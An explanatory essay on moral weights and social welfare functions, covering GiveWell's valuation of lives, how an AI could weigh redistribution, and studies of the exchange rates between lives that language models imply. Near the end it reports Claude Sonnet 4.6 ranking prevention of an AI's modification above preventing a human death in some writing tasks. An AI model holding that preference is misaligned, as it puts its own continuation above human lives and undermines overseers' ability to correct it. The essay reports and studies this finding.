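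Other results suggest caution. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), only about a third of people could say whether a risk of 1 in 100 was larger than one of 2 in 1,000. In an early pilot, people offered a vaccine 30 times as effective would pay only about twice as much. Answers to one set of questions implied that saving people over 40 had negative value. People may also have wanted to appear generous to the interviewer, since households in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine when spending real money.

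GiveWell converted the answers into its own unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. This unit is logarithmic, so a doubling from $300 counts the same as a doubling from $3,000.

| Source of the weights | Saving a child under 5 | Saving someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell employees, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, what people would pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
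| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 |

The change was large enough to reverse some decisions. Suppose that for the same money one charity could save a young child and another could double the consumption of 80 people for a year. Doubling their consumption has a value of 80 under both sets of weights, but the value of saving the child rises from 47 to 100, so a funder using the new weights would choose the first charity instead of the second.

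The survey helped change how GiveWell trades lives against income, though GiveWell combined the survey's values with other arguments for giving health more weight. GiveWell explained in 2020 that it did not trust the survey to give a coherent picture of what people wanted. For example, respondents valued seven- and eight-year-olds much more highly than six- and nine-year-olds, probably by chance. So GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they valued saving people at different ages. It gave their answers 60 percent of the weight, a former set of staff weights 10 percent, and years of life lost 30 percent, partly as a substitute for the survey. It kept the overall value of a life at 100 times that of a year of doubled consumption.

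Accounts of the survey's effect on spending differ. GiveWell wrote in 2019 that the new weights had no major effect on that year's recommendations. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the survey with moving more money to health charities, especially those that save young children. Both accounts can be true because GiveWell's statement covers only the first year, and the weights remained in use after that.

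In 2025, GiveWell paid for pilot surveys in Kenya and India to test whether better methods would give clearer answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that they did not. The Kenyan results were broadly similar to those from 2019, and about a quarter of people still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash payments. This similarity makes it less likely that people refused only because they were confused. People who sincerely hold this view have no exchange rate between lives and cash, so any rate an AI reports for them is its own assumption.

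GiveWell (2025) calls its own approach unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale. It now values saving a five-year-old at 134 and saving a forty-year-old at 86, and it estimates that doubling the value it places on extra consumption could bring some income programmes above its funding threshold. These values now affect how a larger amount of money is spent. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028.

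## How would a welfare-maximising AI decide who gains and who loses from redistribution?

A government that redistributes money through taxes decides who loses as well as who gains, whereas a charity evaluator such as GiveWell decides only whom to help with money that donors have already given. An AI advising the government therefore needs a rule for weighing one group's gain against another's loss. This rule is called a social welfare function, and it ranks outcomes based on everyone's welfare levels.

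### Four social welfare functions

In the table, *uᵢ* is the welfare of person *i*, Σ is the sum over everyone, and *W* is the score the AI tries to maximise.

| Rule | Formula | When a gain counts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *W* = Σ *uᵢ* | Always, and equally for everyone |
| Prioritarian | *W* = Σ *g*(*uᵢ*) | Always, but more for the worse off |
| Sufficiency | *W* = −Σ max(0, *s* − *uᵢ*) | Only until the person reaches the threshold *s* |
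| Worst-off-first | *W* = the lowest *uᵢ* | Only if it raises the lowest level |

The function *g* rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare, as a square root does. The threshold *s* is the level at which a person has enough.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of rules in which a number α sets how strongly the AI objects to inequality:

*W* = Σ *uᵢ*^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α)

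With α = 0, the rule is the utilitarian sum. Values above 0 are prioritarian, and as α grows the rule comes closer to putting the worst-off first. (Their version omits the division by 1 − α. Without it, more welfare would count as worse when α is above 1.) At α = 1, the AI instead adds the logarithms of people's utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of those utilities, which economists call the Nash product.

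Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a similar family of welfare functions to define an aligned AI as one that always acts to maximise expected social welfare, with later years counting for less. They leave open which member of the family to use, because that depends on which comparisons between people the utility numbers allow. An AI that can compare people's gains and losses, but not their levels of utility, can add utilities but cannot identify who is worst off. If it can compare only levels, it can identify the worst off, but adding utilities is meaningless.

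### One transfer under every rule

Suppose two groups are the same size. Everyone in the richer group has an income of €40,000 a year, and everyone in the poorer group has €4,000. An AI is considering a tax that would move €2,000 per person from the richer group to the poorer one, leaving incomes of €38,000 and €6,000. If utility is the natural logarithm of income, each richer person loses ln(40/38) = 0.051 and each poorer person gains ln(6/4) = 0.405.

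The table gives the score for one person from each group. The last column allows for waste, since collecting taxes costs money and can lead people to work less.

| Rule | Score without the transfer | Score with it | Worth doing if each poorer person receives more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, utility linear in money | 44 | 44 | €2,000 |
| Utilitarian, logarithmic utility | 5.08 | 5.43 | €211 |
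| Prioritarian, square root of logarithmic utility | 3.10 | 3.25 | €129 |
| Sufficiency, with €5,000 as enough | −0.22 | 0 | €0 |
| Worst-off-first | 1.39 | 1.79 | €0 |

If utility is logarithmic in money, a utilitarian AI would make the transfer even if almost nine-tenths of the money were lost on the way. If utility were linear in money, the AI would be indifferent to the transfer even if no money were lost. The utilitarian case for redistribution therefore depends on money mattering less to people who have more of it.

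The rules differ more in how much they would redistribute. If nothing was wasted, a utilitarian AI with logarithmic utility would keep transferring money until everyone had €22,000. A sufficiency AI would stop after the first €1,000, because the poorer group would then have enough. If its threshold were €3,000, it would have no reason to transfer anything. It could oppose the transfer if each group had its own threshold based on local expectations. With thresholds of €39,000 and €3,500, the tax would push the richer group below its threshold, while the poorer group was already above its own.

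A prioritarian AI also has to decide which level of welfare counts as zero. The scale used here sets zero at an income of €1,000, and the poorer person's gain counts 12 times as much as the richer person's loss. If zero were set at an income of €1, the ratio would be 8.8. The utilitarian ratio is 7.9 in both cases, because moving the zero does not change either person's gain or loss.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

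Harsanyi gave an argument for the utilitarian formula in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which roughly means that people rank gambles consistently by the average utility they offer. He also assumed that society's ranking satisfies those axioms, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

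A prioritarian AI can reject an option that everyone affected prefers. Suppose a single coin flip will give everyone in a village a welfare of either 9 or 1. The average is 5, so every villager is indifferent between the flip and a certain 5. But a prioritarian AI that adds up the square roots of people's welfare scores the flip at (3 + 1)/2 = 2 per person and the certain outcome at 2.24, so it prefers the certain outcome. It would even turn down a slightly better gamble that every villager wanted. A prioritarian can answer that if the coin lands badly, everyone will have a bad life, and the fair odds won't help them. Still, overruling a unanimous village is a real drawback of the view.

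The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices among gambles stay the same if we multiply all their utilities by 10, so we can't use those choices to compare one person's units with another's. In the transfer example, the AI used the same logarithm for both groups. If a unit of the richer group's utility stood for eight times as much welfare as a unit of the poorer group's, the loss would be 0.41, slightly more than the gain, and the AI would not make the transfer.

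A designer might try to be fair by scoring each person's welfare from 0 for their worst available option to 1 for their best. If the only options are the transfer and no transfer, the richer group loses 1 from the transfer and the poorer group gains 1, so the AI is indifferent. If the designer adds a third option, full equality at €22,000 each, the richer group's loss from the €2,000 transfer shrinks to 0.09 and the poorer group's gain to 0.24. The AI now prefers the €2,000 transfer to both alternatives, although nobody feels differently about it. Scaling by range avoids interpersonal comparisons only by making the AI's choice depend on which other options are available.

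### Starting points that block the transfer

So far the AI has compared final levels of welfare. It may decide differently if it measures gains and losses relative to the present distribution and gives losses extra weight.

With logarithmic utility, the weight on losses, λ, would have to exceed 0.405/0.051, or about 7.9, to block the transfer. That is far above the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from their students' choices. If the model also counts consumption itself, with η = 1, the threshold rises to 14.8. With utility linear in money, however, any λ above 1 blocks the transfer, because the loss and the gain are equal before weighting. The same AI would refuse to reverse the transfer if it had already happened, so it would keep whichever distribution was already in place.

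An AI that applied Tversky and Kahneman's value function directly to the money would also reject the transfer, because the loss would outweigh the gain regardless of the two groups' incomes.

A rule that nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo would block the transfer on any utility scale, even if the €2,000 paid for an operation that saved a poorer person's life.

Bargaining theory offers another way to use a starting point. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, each side has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The AI considers only outcomes that leave neither side below its disagreement point, and picks the one that maximises the product of their gains from it. Unlike a sum, the product ranks outcomes the same way if we multiply one side's utilities by 8. This avoids the question that Harsanyi's theorem left open, but someone has to choose the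 disagreement point.

If the baseline is the status quo, any transfer would make the richer group worse off, so the AI approves none. If the baseline is zero for both groups, a €2,000 transfer raises the product of their incomes in thousands from 40 × 4 = 160 to 38 × 6 = 228, so the AI approves it. The best transfer from that baseline is €18,000, which makes the incomes equal. If the richer group could keep €30,000 without an agreement and the poorer group would have nothing, the best transfer is only €3,000. This may be a good prediction of what the two groups would agree to, but it rewards the richer group for having more to fall back on without an agreement.

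Many people find the Nash product fair when dividing a benefit. Moore and colleagues asked participants to choose the best compromise among health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). When the two rules led to different choices, participants strongly preferred the option with the higher product. The word "compromise" may have encouraged this, and the rules led to different choices in only about 17 percent of randomly generated scenarios. The study also measured every gain from zero and nobody lost anything, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge a transfer.

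Adaptation can undo the case for the transfer even if losses get no special weight. Suppose both groups have fully adapted to their incomes and rate their lives at 7 out of 10. An AI that treats these ratings as welfare would consider neither group worse off, so it would have no prioritarian reason to favour the poorer one. If the transfer lowered the richer group's rating to 6.9 and raised the poorer group's to 7.4, a utilitarian AI would still approve it, at least until people adapted again. A worst-off-first AI would reject it because the lowest rating would fall, even though the richer group has €40,000 and the poorer group €4,000. Adaptation this complete is probably rare, since only a minority of the slum households in the Latin American housing lottery had been satisfied with their lives beforehand.

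### Is pre-tax income a neutral baseline?

Calling the tax a loss of €2,000 assumes that the full €40,000 belonged to the richer person. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel deny this. They argue that a modern salary depends on institutions such as courts, contracts and a currency, which depend on a government, which depends on taxes. Laws and conventions create property rights, and the tax system is a central part of those laws. So what people own is settled only once the tax rules apply, and taxation doesn't take away something they already owned. Murphy and Nagel conclude that we should judge the results of the whole economic system, not the burden a tax puts on pre-tax income.

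Suppose the €2,000 tax has been law for years. An AI that uses gross pay as its baseline records a loss for the richer person every year. If it instead uses what each person is entitled to under current law, it records no loss from the tax and would count repeal as a loss for the poorer group. The rule that nobody may fall below the baseline forbids the tax under the first baseline and its repeal under the second.

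Gross pay is also not what people would earn without an income tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Redistribution* (2004) points out that without the tax there would be different jobs at different wages, and that the resulting incomes are very hard even to guess. The entry considers several other baselines, including a state of nature, an unregulated market and a system that meets everyone's basic needs as far as possible, and finds none of them obviously more neutral than the rest. Under the basic-needs baseline, an economy that leaves people poor through no fault of their own is already harming them. Some philosophers therefore regard a tax that pays for basic needs as compensation for harm rather than a gift from the taxpayer.

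Rejecting the pre-tax baseline doesn't show that the transfer is right. *Taxes, Property, Justice*, which takes the same position as Murphy and Nagel, says that people who reject the baseline can still hold any view, from left to right, about which tax rates are best. For an AI that maximises total welfare, rejecting the baseline removes an objection to the transfer but doesn't change the calculation, because the AI was already comparing whole outcomes.

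### Replies from property rights

In *Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?* (2017), the philosopher Michael Huemer defends the ordinary view that taxation takes people's property. He first answers the objection that taxpayers would have little or no income without taxes. Huemer imagines a burglar who steals $500 from a company that sells protection against burglary, then argues that the company would never have had the money without burglars. This defence fails because the relevant question is what the company would have had without this particular burglary. Similarly, each taxpayer would have more money if the state had exempted that person alone.

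Huemer also thinks a counterfactual test is the wrong way to identify theft. Suppose a seller forces you to buy yarn every month, and you knit it into sweaters whose profits pay for the next month's yarn. You would not have had the money without the yarn, and you may even be better off, but the seller is still violating your rights.

Huemer's remaining examples concern whether the law creates property. A traveller far from any government finds a hermit's hut, sleeps in it, eats the hermit's food and paints the hut for fun. The traveller has wronged the hermit, so some property rights exist without laws. Conversely, the law in the American South recognised slaves as property, but people who helped slaves escape violated nobody's rights. Murphy and Nagel could say that only a reasonably just legal system creates genuine property. Huemer answers that this doesn't explain why stealing honestly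 earned money was still wrong in that society. He accepts that laws must settle details, such as how high above a house an aircraft may fly, but he thinks demanding a share of a neighbour's income under threat of imprisonment violates property rights on any normal view.

These examples show that property isn't purely a creation of the law, but not how much of a modern salary is like the hermit's hut. *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* accepts that people have a right to the fruits of their labour, but argues that nobody can say what those fruits are without legal and social rules about fair bargaining and pricing. On this view, Murphy and Nagel's conclusion about pre-tax income is right, but their argument for it is wrong.

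Other positions fall in between. *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* argues that taxation does not in itself infringe any moral entitlement, but that excessive taxation does, because the reasons for having private property also set standards for what owners should be able to keep. Vallentyne (2012), in *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights*, concludes that taxing something cannot be just if its owner has full moral ownership of it, but can be just under several forms of nearly full ownership.

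A purely welfarist AI gives rights no weight apart from their effects on welfare, so it cannot accept Huemer's objection as he intends it. It can consider those effects, such as people working less when they expect to lose what they earn. Huemer allows that sufficiently serious reasons may justify taxation, and argues only that a slightly better use for the money does not. A designer who agreed could require the gain from a transfer to be at least a set multiple of the loss. The example would meet any multiple up to 7.9 on the logarithmic scale, but none above 1 if utility is linear in money.

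### Expectations that the state created

Someone who accepts Murphy and Nagel's argument can still object to a sudden tax. People in the richer group may have taken out mortgages and chosen careers expecting to keep their pay. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, the philosopher Alexander Brown traces this concern to Jeremy Bentham, who thought that, so far as events depend on the law, they should match the expectations the law has created. This implies that changes to people's entitlements should apply only to the future. Even when an expectation rested on custom rather than law, Bentham gave extra weight to preventing the pain of disappointment.

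A welfarist AI can adopt Bentham's reasoning directly, because disappointment and ruined plans make people's lives worse. This reasoning supports giving notice and phasing the tax in, but not exempting the richer group forever, since people who know that a tax will start in three years can plan for it.

Philosophers disagree about which expectations deserve protection. Rawls held that people who do their part under just arrangements have a right to the benefits set out in the rules. But as *Legitimate Expectations in Theory, Practice, and Punishment* points out, this applies only if the scheme is fully just, and plausibly no real one is. Brown discusses Allen Buchanan's reading of Rawls, on which expectations lose their legitimacy as soon as the institutions they are based on become unjust. That seems too harsh on, for example, a family that bought its house in good faith.

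On Brown's account, an expectation is legitimate if the public body responsible for a decision led someone to form it. The body then has a duty to fulfil the expectation unless it has stronger reasons not to, and Brown has argued elsewhere that it should compensate people for their losses if it doesn't. This could cover both Nigeria's Band A electricity customers and a poor family counting on a benefit a ministry promised. Unlike a local-expectations standard, Brown's account protects people from broken commitments and never treats low expectations as a reason to give someone less.

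### Limiting the harm to any person or group

An AI could aim for the highest total welfare and still refuse to let anyone lose too much. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to build one that makes many choices between two options. They describe each option by its features, such as how many years of life a kidney transplant would add and how long the patient has waited. From each person's own choices, they estimate how much that person cares about each feature, which gives the person's utility for every option. The welfare that the AI brings someone is the average, over all its decisions, of

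(utility of A − utility of B) × (probability that the AI picks A − ½)

The ½ makes a coin toss the baseline. If someone prefers A by 4 units and the AI picks A 90 percent of the time, their welfare is 4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.6. If the AI picks A only 10 percent of the time, their welfare is −1.6, which means they are worse off than if the AI had tossed a coin.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one list of numbers, which they call the AI's impact, captures everything about the AI's decisions that affects anyone's welfare. The list has an entry for each feature, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries. A computer can therefore find the impact with the highest total welfare that also keeps every person *n* at or above a floor, *bₙ*. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. The designer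 can also set a floor for a group's average welfare, although some members may then fall well below it.

They tested the method on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. Some of them ended up worse off than under a random choice, both when the AI maximised total welfare and when it learned from everyone's pooled feedback, which is how companies usually train chatbots. Welfare floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but they lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people, which required choices that made nearly everyone else worse off.

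"Harm" has a narrow meaning in these experiments. The people who chose between kidney patients were not the patients, so a floor protects participants with unusual views on who should get a kidney rather than the patients who need one. To protect the people a decision affects, a designer would need those people's utilities.

The method also has the same scaling problem as Harsanyi's theorem. It infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a decisive person can count for more than a hesitant one with just as much at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when an AI is trained in the usual way on noisy feedback, people gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. Letting a randomly chosen person settle each question removes that incentive, but in their data it lost 16 to 42 percent of the achievable welfare, with the smallest loss for questions about kidneys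 and the largest for trolley problems.

### How another baseline protects different people

Suppose the AI can choose any probability of making the €2,000 transfer, but the designer requires that neither group's expected welfare fall below a baseline. Utility is logarithmic, and the AI makes no other decisions.

| Baseline for the floor | Group whose floor limits the AI | Probability that the AI makes the transfer |
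|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Richer | 0 |
| Random choice | Both | ½ |
| Transfer already in law | Poorer | 1 |

Using a random choice as the baseline seems neutral, but it forces the AI to toss a coin when there is only one decision to make. The richer group loses if the probability of choosing the poorer group's preferred option rises above one half, and the poorer group loses if it falls below. This holds even though the poorer group has almost eight times as much at stake. Letting each group lose up to 5 percent of the most it could gain over a coin toss raises the probability only to 52.5 percent.

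The floor works better across many decisions. Suppose the AI must also choose whether to build a railway that would raise the richer group's utility by 0.06 and lower the poorer group's by 0.02. If it builds the railway and makes the transfer, both groups do better over the two decisions than they would with two coin tosses, because the richer group's gain of 0.06 from the railway exceeds its loss of 0.051 from the tax. A floor at the status quo would also allow both, for the same reason. The order in which a government raises the decisions would then matter, because a tax that fails on its own could pass alongside a railway.

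Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer limit, which they call public spirit. Each person accepts some loss if society gains enough from it, and a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much. Measured from the status quo, the transfer is acceptable to the richer group if

(1 − γ) × 0.051 ≤ γ × 0.177

where 0.177 is the average gain per person across both groups. Any γ above about 0.22 satisfies this. With γ at 0, the richer group has a veto over any loss, and with γ at 1, only the average matters. The limit still needs a baseline, because the 0.051 counts as the richer group's loss only if the AI starts from the distribution without the transfer.

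## Which baselines do current AI models appear to use?

Nobody writes down a formula for how a chatbot should compare harms in Nigeria with harms in Japan, so researchers have to infer the baseline from the model's answers. Asking directly whether the model favours any country may not help, because the answer can be no even when the model's choices imply that it does. By contrast, economists who valued lives by income for the 1995 climate report had to publish their figures, so India's delegation could find the baseline and object to it.

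### From choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of short descriptions, such as one number of people saved from a terminal illness in one country and another number saved elsewhere. They told the model that both options were observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state it would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders because a model with no preference often picks the same letter whichever option it stands for.

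They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If *x* is 1 unit better on average and both variances are ½, the model should pick *x* 84 percent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match all the answers.

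To get an exchange rate, which is how many units of one outcome a model treats as equal to one unit of another, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people and fitted a curve for each group:

*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people, *a* measures how much the model responds to numbers, and *b* is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two groups' curves are equally high. If both groups have the same *a*, one person in the first group counts for as many people in the second as

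exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂) ÷ *a*)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, weighted one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives. Among the 11 countries, Nigerian lives received the most weight, followed by lives in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

The size of these rates depends heavily on *a*. Suppose the model slightly prefers news about the first group, so that *b*₁ − *b*₂ = 0.46. If *a* = 1, one person in the first group counts as much as 1.6 people in the second. If *a* = 0.2, the same preference makes one person count as much as ten. A tenfold rate can therefore come from a model that responds strongly to nationality or from one that barely responds to the number of people. Human respondents can also barely respond to the number of people, as the vaccine question in GiveWell's pilot survey showed.

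GPT-4o's ranking puts most of the poorest countries at the top, which is roughly the reverse of what income-based values of life would give. A prioritarian who thought Nigerians were worse off than Americans might produce the same order, and so might a model trained to avoid any appearance of favouring rich countries. GPT-4o may also have been answering a different question.

### Good news compared with what?

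A critic who reran the experiment argued that the models may have been choosing which news would be better to hear, because the prompt doesn't specify that choosing one group means the other group dies. How good news is depends on what one already expected. News that a Nigerian has been saved from malaria is simply good, because malaria is common in Nigeria. The same news about an American is more worrying, because it may mean that malaria is spreading in the United States. Someone who cared equally about both people could still prefer the news about the Nigerian.

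If the critic is right, the baseline in these experiments is the model's forecast for each country. This is similar to a local-expectations standard, but it uses the model's forecast instead of residents' expectations.

The critic tested this by rewording each option to state who would be saved and who would die. The gaps shrank considerably.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Reworded |
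|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

*Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the wording was deliberate. The prompt was meant to make the model compare states of the world with an assumed baseline, and spelling out the deaths describes different states, so the utilities should differ. The team had also tried adding "who would otherwise die" to rule out the effect of better healthcare in some countries, and the gaps had barely changed in size. The author later argued that the question about terminal illness already implied that only one group would be saved.

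These replies are hard to reconcile. If GPT-4o was already answering as though the other group would die, saying so should not have cut the American–Japanese rate from 6.2 to 1.7. If it wasn't, the original rates measure how welcome a piece of news is, and describing them as the value of a life is misleading. The reworded rates aren't necessarily the true ones either, since mentioning deaths on both sides may prompt more even-handed answers.

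The first author also reported, without giving figures, that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1, the rate an absolute standard that counts every life equally would give. An AI deciding where to send ambulances or food would probably reason first, so the answers it gives after reasoning matter more than its immediate ones. But a low-cost system that sorts thousands of requests without reasoning could still act on its immediate answers.

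### Newer models and loaded words

In October 2025, another independent analyst applied a similar method to newer models, mostly comparing people by race, sex and immigration status. The results varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person one-eighth as much as saving a Black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. OpenAI's GPT-5 valued white people about one-twentieth as much as other racial groups, which it valued almost equally. Of the models tested, only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued people almost equally across both race and sex.

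The problem of comparing news applies to these results too. One result also suggests that the models were partly reacting to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in its list and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two phrases describe the same people. No welfare baseline could produce that difference. It more likely arose because the first phrase usually appears in sympathetic writing and the second in hostile writing. Country names also carry associations, which may explain some of GPT-4o's ranking.

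### The same model on a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options, added typing errors or put unrelated software logs in front. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the model's task itself. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. In one condition they asked the bare question. In the other four, the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) before choosing.

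One part of the study used 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, and saving animals. The overall ranking of these outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The models nearly always ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above falling into debt.

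The exchange rates were much less stable. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest rate across the five tasks by the smallest. The median ratio averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for the smallest model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ratio of 2.47, a model that valued one outcome at twice another in an essay might value it at nearly five times the other in a Reddit post. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

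Some of this variation is noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if the underlying value is the same. The average difference between two tasks was smaller, a factor of 1.55. But in a companion experiment on country rankings, changing the task significantly changed one model's answers in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question and 5 percent for changing how much randomness the model used.

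These rates also depend on a baseline. Choices between pairs show only the difference between two utilities, so Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one utility by another. If saving a life is 3 units above no change and a sum of money is 1 unit above, the rate is 3 to 1. If the zero were one unit lower, the same choices would give a rate of 4 to 2, or 2 to 1. The factor of 2.47 therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's figure of ten American lives, which came from varying the number of people.

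Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared populations consistently, ranking the outcomes involving human life in almost the same order in every task. It was less consistent about how those outcomes ranked against others. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did the same for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks. Qwen3, a Chinese model, compared populations less consistently. The correlation between its rankings of human-life outcomes fell to 0.42 for the two tasks that differed most.

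This makes it risky to say that a model "uses" a particular baseline. If a ministry tested a model with bare questions and then had it draft news releases about aid, the ministry would not know which exchange rates the releases reflected. The bare question also gave some of the most unusual answers of the five, so it isn't a neutral starting point.

### An hour of waiting in 193 countries

The clearest evidence that some models adjust to local conditions comes from a more ordinary decision. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told five models to act as a personal assistant for a user who had just arrived at an appointment. The user had nothing else planned that day, and the assistant had to accept or refuse a partial refund of between $1 and $25 for waiting an hour. He, Goethals and colleagues varied only the offer and the user's country, and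 estimated the offer at which each model switched from refusing to accepting.

This amount averaged $7.5 for African countries and $12.2 for European ones across the models and three wordings of the prompt. Every model gave its highest average to Europe, and all but Mistral Large 3 gave their lowest to Africa. The last column shows the share of the variation between countries that a linear fit on average income explains.

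| Model | Africa | Europe | Variation explained by average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $20.7 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $6.6 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $6.3 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $8.8 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $18.5 | 24% |

DeepSeek and GLM, both from Chinese companies, follow local income closely. Their answers fit a standard method in transport economics, which values an hour of someone's time at a share of what they could earn in that hour. GLM's African figure is close to the study's $1 minimum, so the true gap may be wider than the table shows.

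For the other three models, the result depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-5.4 Mini gave nearly the same amount in almost every country under the first version, but distinguished clearly between continents under the other two. Mistral Large 3 varied its answers under two versions and required the full $25 in all 193 countries under the third. The three prompts mean the same thing, so a paraphrase was enough to move these models between something like a local standard and a single amount for everyone.

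Income doesn't fully explain the pattern, even for the models whose amounts track it. He and colleagues also predicted each country's amount from its economic output per person. About half of African and European countries had amounts above the prediction, compared with only 28 percent of Asian countries and 24 percent of South American ones. For DeepSeek and GLM, every South American country's amount was below the prediction. A user in South America would get a lower figure than one in an equally productive country elsewhere, and local wages can't easily justify that difference.

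He and colleagues decline to say which behaviour is fair. They note that some variation is reasonable because wages, living costs and the real cost of a delay differ between countries, but that people could also see it as unfair to value human time differently.

Their caution is justified, because a higher figure isn't always better for the user. If an assistant won't accept less than $13, a user in a poor country who would gladly wait an hour for $5 gets nothing. If the assistant accepts $1, the user gets paid but may miss a better offer, since a company that knows how the assistant behaves will offer its African customers a dollar and its European customers six. A single minimum for everyone would cause the first problem in poor countries, and a minimum tied to local income would cause the second. An assistant could avoid both by asking users what their time is worth to them and bargaining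 for more.

In the experiment on saving lives, GPT-4o favoured poorer countries, while the models in the delay experiment set a lower price on an hour in poorer countries. Part of the difference may come from testing different models. But the baseline may also depend on the scale used in the question, because a question about payment invites an answer based on what people earn, whereas a question about terminal illness does not.

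### How strongly should income count?

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) tests six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with methods that environmental economists have used for decades to check survey answers about goods with no market price. It reuses a published survey in which American households voted on whether to pay an annual tax for cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model had to advise a household of four how to vote, at taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year and at three income levels.

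Economic theory predicts how a sensible answer should change, even though it can't determine what clean water is worth to the household. Support should fall as the tax rises, a policy that delivers everything another does and more should be worth at least as much, and a richer household should be willing to pay more.

Some older models failed the first test. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the same model for the most that a household earning $100,000 should pay, and its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Because its votes didn't change with the size of the tax, they are of little use for measuring how much households in different places value clean water.

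The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score. But the values they gave were higher than those of the people who took the original survey, about four times as high for Sonnet 5 and six times for Terra. The models' values also rose faster with income. Surveys of people usually find an income elasticity well below 1, while the newest models' answers implied elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2. When a household's income rose from $35,000 to $75,000, the value therefore rose by a factor of between 2.1 and 5.3.

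This could be sensible advice for one household, since a poor family has more urgent uses for its money. But it would be a worse measure of harm to different populations than asking them, because willingness to pay already understates what poor people lose, and these models' answers would understate it further. Alexander and Kling stress that a model that passes their tests gives coherent answers, but not necessarily correct ones. A model could pass by multiplying income by a fixed percentage, regardless of what the water is used for.

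### One income curve for every country

An AI could avoid measuring harms in money by predicting how satisfied people would be under each option. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how well four older models predict life satisfaction. They gave each model the country, income, health, education and other World Values Survey answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries, and asked it to predict each person's life satisfaction out of ten. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple statistical formula that the researchers had fitted to another part of the same survey.

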